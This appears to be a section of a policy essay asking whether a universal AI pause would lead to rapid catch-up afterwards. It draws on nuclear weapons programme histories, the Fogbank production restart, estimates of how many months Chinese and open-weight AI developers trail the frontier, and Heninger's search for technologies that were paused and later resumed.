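The United States built the first atomic bomb in three years, from 1942 to 1945, without knowing at the start whether one would work. Every country that has built one since has taken at least as long, even though it knew that a bomb would work and had more published science to draw on.

Japanese cotton mills and Korean chip makers, by contrast, made the same advances in much less time than the leaders had taken. Nuclear weapons are also relevant to a pause because the United States stopped making some weapon parts for years and then had to start again.

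### How long each programme took

The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), lists 17 countries that decided to seek the bomb. The count runs from that decision to the first successful test, or to the first working weapons if the country did not test one:

| Country | Start | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 | Success |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 | Success |
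| Britain | 1946 | 6 | Success |
| France | 1954 | 6 | Success |
| China | 1955 | 9 | Success |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 | Success |
| India | 1964 | 10 | Success |
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | Gave up |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | Gave up |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | Success |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | Success |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | Gave up |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | Gave up |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | Success |
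| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | Gave up |
| Iran | 1985 | 26 so far | Unresolved when Hymans wrote |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 | Gave up |

Hymans warns that all such lists are unreliable, because governments hide these programmes. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, gives South Africa eight years instead of five, and Israel about eleven instead of 15. The Soviet figure leaves out a small wartime project that the physicist Igor Kurchatov had directed since 1942. If that project is included, the Soviet Union took seven years.

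If the three years the United States took are the normal pace, the Soviet Union worked at three quarters of that pace, Britain and France at half, China at a third and North Korea at about a tenth. This comparison is unfair to the followers, because few countries could match the American effort. The workforce building the reactors at Hanford, Washington, alone reached 45,000 people. The followers' extra knowledge may have helped them, but it wasn't enough to make up for having less money, less industry and fewer trained people.

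Most followers were quicker than the United States at the next step, from an atomic bomb to the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. By MacKenzie's dates, this took the United States seven years, the Soviet Union four, Britain five, China three and France eight. By then each follower had laboratories and experienced staff, and knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, which the Americans had seriously doubted. China took less than half as long as the United States, which looks much more like ordinary catch-up.

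### What the followers gained

The followers' biggest advantage was probably proof that a bomb was possible. Until 1945 the Soviet government did not think a bomb feasible enough to justify an effort on the American scale. After Hiroshima, Stalin immediately ordered a crash programme and told Kurchatov to ask for anything he needed, according to The New York Review of Books. Britain's 1952 test also changed minds in France, where many people had thought only a superpower could build a bomb.

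Followers also learned what to work on. The Americans had pursued several approaches at once because nobody knew which would succeed. In 1945 their government published an official history, the Smyth Report, which revealed enough for later programmes to concentrate their resources. AI developers after a universal pause would be more like the Americans in 1942 than the Soviets in 1945, because nobody ahead of them would have shown which approaches work.

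Britain had trained people as well. More than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the American design laboratory, before an American law ended the collaboration in 1946. They had to leave their papers behind, so they wrote a manual from memory to avoid repeating the work, but they repeated much of it anyway. In 1944 British planners expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the programme employed over 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

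China got training from the Soviet Union but little help with bomb design. The Soviet Union taught thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers but broke its promise to supply a sample bomb. The Chinese remembered the Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak".

The Soviet Union had spies in the American programme. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the American bomb design in 1945. Researchers were still identifying other spies decades later, as The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports. The first Soviet test came 49 months after the first American one.

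The historian David Holloway believes that the stolen secrets saved the Soviet programme "months or even years", according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Kurchatov valued them as guidance for research. But Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, said that Soviet scientists still "had to do all the same calculations and experiments". The two accounts are compatible, because the Soviets could use espionage to avoid wrong approaches but still had to build the factories and train the workers themselves.

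American forecasts give a rough check on Holloway's estimate. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 estimate that another country would need about five years, which meant a Soviet bomb in 1951. In 1948 the physicist Arthur Compton expected one no earlier than 1952, and would not have been surprised to wait until 1970. The Soviets tested theirs in 1949, two years before the earlier forecast. Espionage could explain those two years, but the forecasters may also have underestimated Soviet industry, or how far Stalin would go to get a bomb, which included using prisoners to mine much of the uranium.

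### Why later programmes took longer

All seven nuclear weapons programmes that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began in 1970 or later, only three had succeeded by the time Hymans wrote, and those three took about 17 years on average. The economist Thomas Schelling had predicted the opposite trend in 1976, expecting that within ten or fifteen years even countries with little industry would find it easy to build a bomb.

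The average of 17 years is weak evidence, because it comes from three countries that took 5, 18 and 29 years. The fall in the success rate is much stronger evidence. If the ten successes were spread at random over the 17 programmes, the chance that the first seven would all succeed would be about 0.6 percent.

Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, blames bad management for the slow progress of many later programmes. A bomb programme needs thousands of skilled people to cooperate and report problems honestly. They do this best when managers respect their professional judgement, and even Stalin largely left his physicists' community intact. In countries with weak state institutions, nothing stops a ruler from interfering, and frightened scientists hide their problems and blame each other.

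Iraq is Hymans's clearest example. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the programme in the mid-1980s. In 1987 he asked a team leader how long an important machine would take. The team leader thought it would take two years but said one because he was afraid, and Kamel gave him 45 days. The rushed machine broke on its first run. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium. Libya bought everything that the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan had to sell, and inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates.

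Money does not explain the pattern well, since Iraq and Libya had oil wealth and failed, while China succeeded in a decade of famine. In a review of Hymans's book, the Carnegie Endowment (2013) credits China's success to Nie Rongzhen, a gifted organiser who was free to run the programme well. The review accepts that good management matters, but notes that Hymans has a much more ambitious aim, a general theory of how efficient nuclear programmes are.

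Export controls are the most obvious rival explanation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, restricts trade in nuclear technology. Hymans replies that these controls became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, at least twenty years after programmes began to slow down. This is a good reply, but the treaty could also have changed which countries tried. West Germany and Japan had the industry and institutions to build a bomb, but joined the treaty instead. If the treaty kept the most capable countries out, those still trying would have failed more often even if building a bomb had become easier. That possibility is consistent with Hymans's view of why particular programmes failed, but it makes the overall trend less surprising.

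Secrecy probably slowed later programmes too. MacKenzie notes that every programme after China's was covert. A covert programme cannot recruit openly and has to buy equipment through intermediaries. Its government may also delay testing for political reasons, so a late test does not always mean slow work. Pakistan did not test until 1998, about eight years after the date Hymans uses for its success.

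Some analysts think later governments wanted the bomb less. The Americans believed they were racing Nazi Germany, and Stalin was racing the Americans. Hymans argues instead that leaders lose interest because their programmes are going badly, and that France did well with only lukewarm political support. The first claim is plausible for some of the failures, but France's success alone is weak evidence that urgency doesn't matter.

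Official forecasts did not anticipate the slowdown. In the 1990s, most American and Israeli estimates predicted that Iran would get the bomb by 2000. When it did not, officials moved the date to 2005, then 2010, then 2015. Earlier American experts had made the opposite mistake with the Soviet Union, the first country to follow the United States, which got the bomb sooner than they expected.

### Know-how held by people

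MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi give a different reason why information helped followers so little. Physicists can write down how a bomb works in principle, but much of the skill needed to make one is tacit, like riding a bicycle. Without long personal contact with experienced people, followers have to develop the skill again, which may be as hard as it was the first time.

The Americans themselves underestimated how hard it would be to design the bomb. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to join Los Alamos because he thought the work would be too easy. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them solving engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

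Later American experience offers similar evidence. In 1952 the government opened a second design laboratory, Livermore, whose staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed embarrassingly, and it had no success until 1955. But Livermore had deliberately chosen to try something new, so its failures are not a clear test of the argument.

Pakistan's experience is better evidence, if the reports are true. American officials said that China had given Pakistan a complete, proven design, yet Pakistan still needed several years to make it work. Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that the design barely sped up Pakistan's programme.

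MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, conclude that if countries stopped designing weapons and trained no new designers, the skill would die out with the people who had it. Nuclear weapons would then be "uninvented" in a limited sense, and building them again would partly mean reinventing them. Dennis reports that even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 fully experienced designers, and that training one took about ten years.

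MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers, who insisted that computer models could not replace their judgement. The designers had a motive for saying this, because governments were then negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and they could argue against it by saying that their judgement depended on testing. But MacKenzie points out that even the minority of laboratory staff who supported a ban did not deny the importance of such tacit knowledge.

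The long timelines of later programmes are weaker evidence than they look, because nearly every programme had to produce its own nuclear material, a huge industrial job, while designing a weapon. Nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. Other countries' first tests also seem to have succeeded, which counts against the view that every group must learn through its own failures. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge both problems and do not claim to know how many years the need for tacit knowledge adds.

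Another objection is that written knowledge may be enough for capable people. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience in the 1960s to produce a credible design from unclassified sources, and they did. This is a problem for the strongest version of the argument, but they produced only a design on paper, and most of the trouble in Britain and the Soviet Union came in turning a design into a working bomb.

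Machines can also replace tacit knowledge. Dennis gives the example of a standard method for copying DNA, which at first worked only for technicians with "golden hands" and is now built into a machine that any laboratory can buy. Iraq bought a lot of advanced equipment but still lacked people who could use it well, so machines had not replaced skill in nuclear weapons work by 1991, though they may have replaced more of it since.

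Finally, people will not forget that the bomb works, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this alone would make a second invention more likely than the first.

### Restarting production of a warhead material

The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992 and stopped developing new, untested designs. It kept its old weapons and began to replace their ageing parts. Replacing parts in one warhead, the W76, required a material code-named Fogbank, which the country had last made in the 1980s.

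The official account of what went wrong is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government. GAO found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, had kept few records of how to make Fogbank. Almost all the experts had retired or left, and the old production buildings had been demolished, leaving only a small pilot plant.

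The NNSA knew in 2000 that making Fogbank again was one of the biggest risks to the project. It planned to build a new plant, practise in the pilot plant meanwhile, and consider an easier substitute. It soon gave up on the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. It also stopped work at the pilot plant for a while to pay for other projects, and the new plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 the final batches of Fogbank turned out to have problems, and an emergency effort failed to fix them in time.

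The NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million for a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready during the delay. Estimates of the project's total cost ranged from $2.1 billion to $6.2 billion in different years, so the problems added only about 1 to 3 percent.

The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* took the delay as a sign that expertise was disappearing as Cold War scientists retired. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected that GAO had described terrible management, not missing expertise. GAO's account partly supports both readings. The loss of records, people and buildings made the job risky, but GAO also notes that the new plant's one-year delay matches the warhead's almost exactly, and that better management might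 have prevented the delay.

The one-year delay also understates the effect of the halt. The original schedule ran for seven years, from 2000 to 2007, and included a new plant and two years of trial production. A country that had never stopped making Fogbank would not have needed much of that. Still, the NNSA recovered the skill within a decade, so the case supports a modest version of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument: a long halt makes restarting slow and expensive but far from impossible.

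GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2020) lists the same problem, the need to restart dormant production, as a risk for another warhead, the W80-4.

### A halt can shrink the backlog

The overhang argument assumes that people can still do everything at the end of a pause that they could do at the start. Some supporters of nuclear disarmament hope that weapons skills would instead be lost. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes the loss of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse. Others have suggested that disarmed countries could still deter each other by being able to rebuild their weapons quickly. Foreign Policy in Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes Christopher Ford, a sceptic of this idea, who warns that such work can be "terribly hard to re-learn" after a long absence.

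The earlier calculation from Nelson and Phelps's model assumed that practice stood still during a ten-year pause. If practice instead decays by 1 percent a year as people leave and forget, while knowledge grows normally, the same illustrative numbers put practice 26 percent below the path it would have followed, rather than 18 percent. Growth right after the pause is higher, at 4.4 percent a year instead of 3.6, but practice takes almost two and a half years to return to where it was when work stopped. Fast progress after a pause can therefore partly reflect how much people lost, as it did in West Germany.

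AI developers would probably lose less know-how than the makers of Fogbank did. A five-year pause is much shorter than the two-decade gap in Fogbank production, and code and trained models do not degrade in storage. The skill most at risk is managing the largest training runs, which developers could not practise during a ban. Allowing smaller experiments during the pause would preserve more of this skill, but it would also give companies more new ideas to use afterwards.

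## AI developers behind the frontier

AI already has latecomers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the most capable models and keep them *closed*, so customers can use them over the internet but cannot download them. Most Chinese developers and a few American ones instead release *open-weight* models, publishing the numbers a model learns in training so that anyone who has them can run it. Samsung started four years behind and China's railway engineers about forty, but AI followers are only months behind, so three years of data cover several rounds of catching up.

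### How many months behind

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and reports that every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated at that point. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has estimated the lag in hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results on individual skills.

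| Who trails | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, general capability | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, general capability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, general capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
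| Open-weight models, hacking | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI, in Semafor |
| Open-weight models, furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Most of these estimates are between four and eight months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

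### Turning a score into months

Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a score gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford's annual AI Index. That gap could represent a week of progress or a year, so it is of little use until it is converted into time.

Since September 2024 the best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year, as Epoch AI calculates, or 1.17 points a month. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it scores 157.33. The best model then available, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scores 162.48. The lag is therefore

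(162.48 − 157.33) / 14 × 12 ≈ 4.4 months

scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three other ways to do it. One can look for the first frontier model that scored higher than the follower, which for Kimi K3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, 4.4 months earlier. One can take the last frontier model that scored lower, GPT-5.3 Codex, which gives 5.3 months. Or one can fit a line through the leaders' scores and find when it passed 157.3, which gives 5.1 months. scaling01 prefers fitted lines, because companies release models at irregular intervals.

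These figures are less precise than they look. The 90 percent interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and five points correspond to over four months. Scores also change as new test results come in. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in the data Epoch used in May and 152.6 in the September data, a difference of about two months, although the model had not changed.

### Why the tests disagree

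Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier when it came out in April 2026 range from about two months to eight. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, it matched American models from about two months earlier. DeepSeek put the lag at three to six months in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, and CAISI put it at eight months.

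CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to all the results at once, and gives equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It picked its tests before seeing any results. Some were private, so developers could not have trained on them:

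| | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (semi-private) | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

The two models look almost equal on the older public tests, partly because scores are capped at 100 percent, but the harder tests separate them clearly. Overall, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about twelve times DeepSeek's. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in an American lead, but it committed to its tests in advance, and its result agrees with other work. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

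The estimated lag also depends on the statistical rule used. Epoch gets its four-month figure by counting an open model as caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of simulated re-runs of the data. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag is six months. Epoch adds that the true gap may be larger, since leading companies do not always release their best models.

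How far Chinese AI developers trail American ones depends heavily on the skill being measured, as Kimi K3 shows. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought the model had cut the Chinese lag to weeks. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the lag was six months, and at least four. Amodei had said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills. Kimi K3 arrived ten weeks later, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cites it as a sign of how fast such a lead can shrink. But the benchmarks on which Kimi K3 rivalled the leaders mostly measured skills other than hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on a 32-step attack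 on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test with 41 flaws in Chrome's code, it never took full control of the target, while the best models did so in about 20 cases.

Specialised work can show larger gaps. On *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work made by the data company Surge AI, the best Claude model passes 10.8 percent of attempts, while the Chinese models pass between 0 and 1.6 percent. But GPT-6 Astra passes only 4.8 percent, less than Meta's Muse Wonder, so the test measures something rather different from general capability.

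### How followers catch up

Followers learn a lot from published methods and from knowing that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it. And within months of OpenAI's release of o1, the first *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before answering, several other developers had their own. The second case resembles the Soviet bomb project, because o1 showed that the approach was worth a large effort.

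Open weights let a developer start from someone else's finished model instead of from scratch. They also help the leading developers, who can study any open model for free.

Staff who change jobs take tacit knowledge with them, and they move both to and from the leading developers. The leaders pay more. Epoch estimates that early-career research salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for purchasing power. But the United States may be becoming less attractive to researchers. The Next Web (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017.

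The channel that helps followers most is probably *training on a leader's outputs*, which people in the industry loosely call distillation. A developer puts many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1 model as the teacher and smaller Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the students:

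| | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Middle student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of its teacher's skill at contest mathematics but did little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Copying therefore works much better for a narrow skill than for broad knowledge.

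Training a model on another model's outputs does not take much text. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to teach R1's skills, while the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch guesses that this method reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, though it describes its evidence as patchy. Followers still have to do their own *reinforcement learning*, in which a model improves through trial and error.

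Leaders can try to stop latecomers from distilling their models. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) lists a White House memorandum, bills in both houses of Congress, and a joint effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It describes distillation as a normal industry technique that American companies have relabelled as theft.

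### Cheaper is not the same as better

Followers also gain because matching an old model keeps getting cheaper. In an August 2025 analysis for Epoch, Somala and Emberson found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less before. Matching older models does not advance the frontier. Epoch thinks that, of the ways a developer with little compute could compete, only inventing better methods than the leaders' could put it ahead of them.

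Estimates differ widely on how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training. A common estimate is that they made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times more efficient each year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce this figure by testing the main innovations one at a time on small models. After adding other published results, they could account for a gain of less than 100 times. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Small developers have therefore gained much less from better algorithms than the common estimate suggests, and large ones have gained more.

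Another method is to look for pairs of models with similar scores and compare their training compute. Epoch's data from May 2026 allow several such comparisons:

| Earlier model | Later model | Time between | Score change | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | DeepSeek-V3 | 21 months | +7 | 6 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | DeepSeek-R1, May version | 3 months | 0 | 8 times |
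| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Kimi K2.5 | 6 months | −2 | 11 times |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 months | −1 | 120 times |

The first pair implies a fall of at least 2.8 times a year, close to the older estimate. The second would imply a fall of several thousand times a year, but algorithms did not improve eightfold between February and May 2025. DeepSeek either used compute more efficiently than Anthropic or had learned from other companies' models. The compute figures for closed models are also partly guesses. The comparison with Grok 4 mostly reflects wasted compute in Grok 4's training.

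None of these methods isolates what a follower could have done alone. The most believable range for general progress is 2.5 to 3 times a year, and the larger savings probably include help from a leader.

### Three followers

The table compares DeepSeek with two richer American followers, xAI and Meta. The last column gives the number of months since Epoch's trend line for the leaders passed the same score. Llama 4 scores below the start of that line, so its figure is the number of months since the first frontier model to score higher.

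| Developer | Model | Released | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, updated | August 2026 | 155.2 | 8 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 152.1 | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 153.9 | 8 |
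| xAI | Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156.2 | 7 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | 7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.6 | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155.2 | 8 |

DeepSeek came closest to the frontier just after reasoning models arrived. It released R1 four months after OpenAI first previewed o1, and trained it with perhaps a tenth of o1's compute. Ten months after R1, V3.2 scored about 7 points more, an impressive gain for only about 5 percent more training compute. But that was roughly half the leaders' pace, and DeepSeek fell behind companies that were improving their methods and also buying more chips. It regained some ground in August 2026, when its updated V4 Pro scored 6 points more than the April version.

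xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, took the opposite approach. It built very large data centres very quickly, and Epoch's rough estimate is that it trained Grok 4 with nearly eight times the compute of GPT-5. In July 2025 this brought xAI within a point of the best model then available. A company two years old had caught up with the leaders, faster than any country or chip maker in this history, though from a starting point where much of the method was public. It did not stay there. A year later it was seven or eight months behind, and in Surge's tax test Grok 4.7 passes 5 percent of attempts, less than half the best Claude model's share.

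Meta was the leading American developer of open-weight models until Llama 4 disappointed in April 2025. It then hired heavily and made its next generation of models closed. After one year, Muse Spark scored almost 20 points more than Llama 4, so Meta advanced about 1.4 times as fast as the frontier. Meta's gap to the frontier widened again over the summer, but by less than it had narrowed. Its Muse Wonder model passes 6 percent of attempts in Surge AI's tax test, slightly more than Grok 4.7 but far less than the best Claude model.

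### A fairly constant lag

Since 2023, Chinese developers have stayed an average of seven months behind the frontier. A follower whose lag stays constant advances at the same speed as the frontier. This pattern resembles the steady gap in Nelson and Phelps's model.

The gap rises and falls around its average. Measured against the same trend line, the best Chinese model was about two months behind in January 2025, over seven months behind in April 2026, and five months behind when Kimi K3 came out. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* attributes this pattern to successive eras of AI, in which one company makes an advance and moves ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites UK AISI figures that also show some narrowing for open models, from 6–10 months behind at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months in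 2026. Moonshot gained about two months on the leaders in the year between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, which means it advanced 1.2 times as fast as they did.

A follower that stays the same number of months behind the frontier is falling further behind in capability, because the frontier now advances faster. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by about 6 points a year, so a seven-month lag equaled 3.5 points. The same lag now equals 8 points.

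Epoch thinks compute is the main limit on followers. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Most of a developer's compute goes to experiments. Even a follower that knew all of a leader's secrets on the day of a release would need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the leader would keep advancing in that time. Chinese developers largely agree. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models (and is not related to the World Bank economist), put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20 percent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. In July Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers because it was short of compute, according to UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*.

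Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger* that it has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In November 2026, Epoch put this at about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to xAI's parent company SpaceX. Colossus 2 must therefore have the capacity of over a million H100s.

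Huawei cannot simply build more chips, because its output depends on supplies of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory in 2026. That ratio should fall to 11 by 2028, but Nvidia should by then get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte as Huawei does, up from almost three times in 2026. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia a lead in total output of about 200 times in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. American export policy could increase China's supply of compute faster than Huawei can. Exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make at home until at least 2028, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

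However, compute cannot be the whole explanation. Between 2 and 13 August 2026, Alibaba, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek each released a model, and all four scored between 155.2 and 156.4. xAI's owner has the world's largest AI data centre, while Alibaba and DeepSeek work under American export controls. The scores may be close by chance, since each is uncertain by about two points either way. But they would also be close if a company's lag depended mainly on how long the leaders' methods take to spread. In that case, compute may determine which companies can lead but matter less for how far behind the others are.

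The lag may grow. Epoch expects leaders to gain more and more from using their own best models for research, which would lengthen the lag even if followers kept the same share of compute.

### What would be left without a leader

If every developer stopped, these channels would be affected very differently:

| Channel | What it gives followers now | After a universal pause |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Ideas that a leader has already proved at full scale | Ideas remain, but nobody has tried the new ones at full scale |
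| Open weights | A newer starting point with each release | Old releases remain, and take nobody past the best of them |
| Staff who move | Fresh know-how from the frontier | Know-how spreads, up to the level the leaders had reached |
| Training on a leader's outputs | A teacher that keeps improving | The teacher stops improving, so copying ends at its level |
| Falling cost | Old capabilities for less compute | Continues if research does, and could move the frontier |

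Only new methods and lower costs could take anyone past the best paused model, and both depend on whether research continues during the pause. Reinforcement learning would also still work, because a model can learn from its own attempts without a better model to copy. The other channels would mostly help followers catch up with the leaders, who are currently about half a year ahead, without advancing the frontier.

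## When a whole technology is paused

A universal pause leaves nobody ahead to copy, so the closest historical comparison is a technology that stopped everywhere and later started again. Very few technologies have done this.

### Several hundred graphs

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger searched for such cases for the research group AI Impacts. He used the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, most of them showing how a technology's cost and output changed over time. He also used 21 case studies of sudden jumps in technology, most of which track a record, such as the energy of the most powerful particle accelerator. Together these sources gave him several hundred graphs.

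Heninger wanted a graph with a clear trend, then a flat stretch, then a steep climb back to the trend. Something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had to cause the flat stretch. The climb had to come from an input that kept improving during the flat stretch, as chips might during an AI pause. He also tried to think of technologies that a government had banned and later fully allowed again.

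He found one near match, the land speed record. It rose from about 134 miles per hour in 1922 to 370 in 1939, when the Second World War interrupted attempts to break it. A driver reached 394 in 1947, and then nobody did better for 16 years. Engines kept improving because air forces wanted jets, but private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record for the first time, at 407. By the end of 1965 the record was just over 600.

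In a little over two years, jet cars took the land speed record from about 23 years behind its pre-war trend to about 9 years behind. The record rose at roughly six times its pre-war pace of about 14 miles per hour a year. Had it kept to that pre-war pace throughout, it would have reached about 730 miles per hour by the end of that period. It then stalled again and never closed the rest of the gap.

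Progress really did stop and then jump, but in a field that few people cared about. Even the most expensive record cars cost no more than tens of millions of dollars. Heninger points out that with more money at stake, someone might have put a jet engine in a car much sooner, which would have made the jump smaller. The car builders could also copy aircraft makers, who had been flying jets for years.

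Other graphs also showed a pause followed by rapid progress, but those pauses had technical causes, so no government could have ended them by lifting a ban. The capacity of optical cables levelled off and then jumped back to its trend because one new generation of cable needed three technical changes at once, where most had needed only one. Particle accelerators advanced in a similar stop-and-go way as new designs replaced ones that had reached their limits.

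Heninger also looked at Prohibition. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while factories in general became much more efficient. He could not find comparable production costs from before and after the ban. But Americans drank less after it than before, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

In many of the remaining graphs, growth after a pause was no faster than before it. Technologies that jumped had more often been speeding up beforehand than standing still.

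### Why catch-up might be rare

Heninger offers three explanations, which he calls speculative. One is that governments seldom lift a ban completely. The people who won the ban are still around when it is due to end, while the industry that opposes it has less money to fight it. In 1974 American biologists paused all experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The Asilomar conference of 1975 let most of them resume under strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the pause. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months, but it became part of a permanent phase-out.

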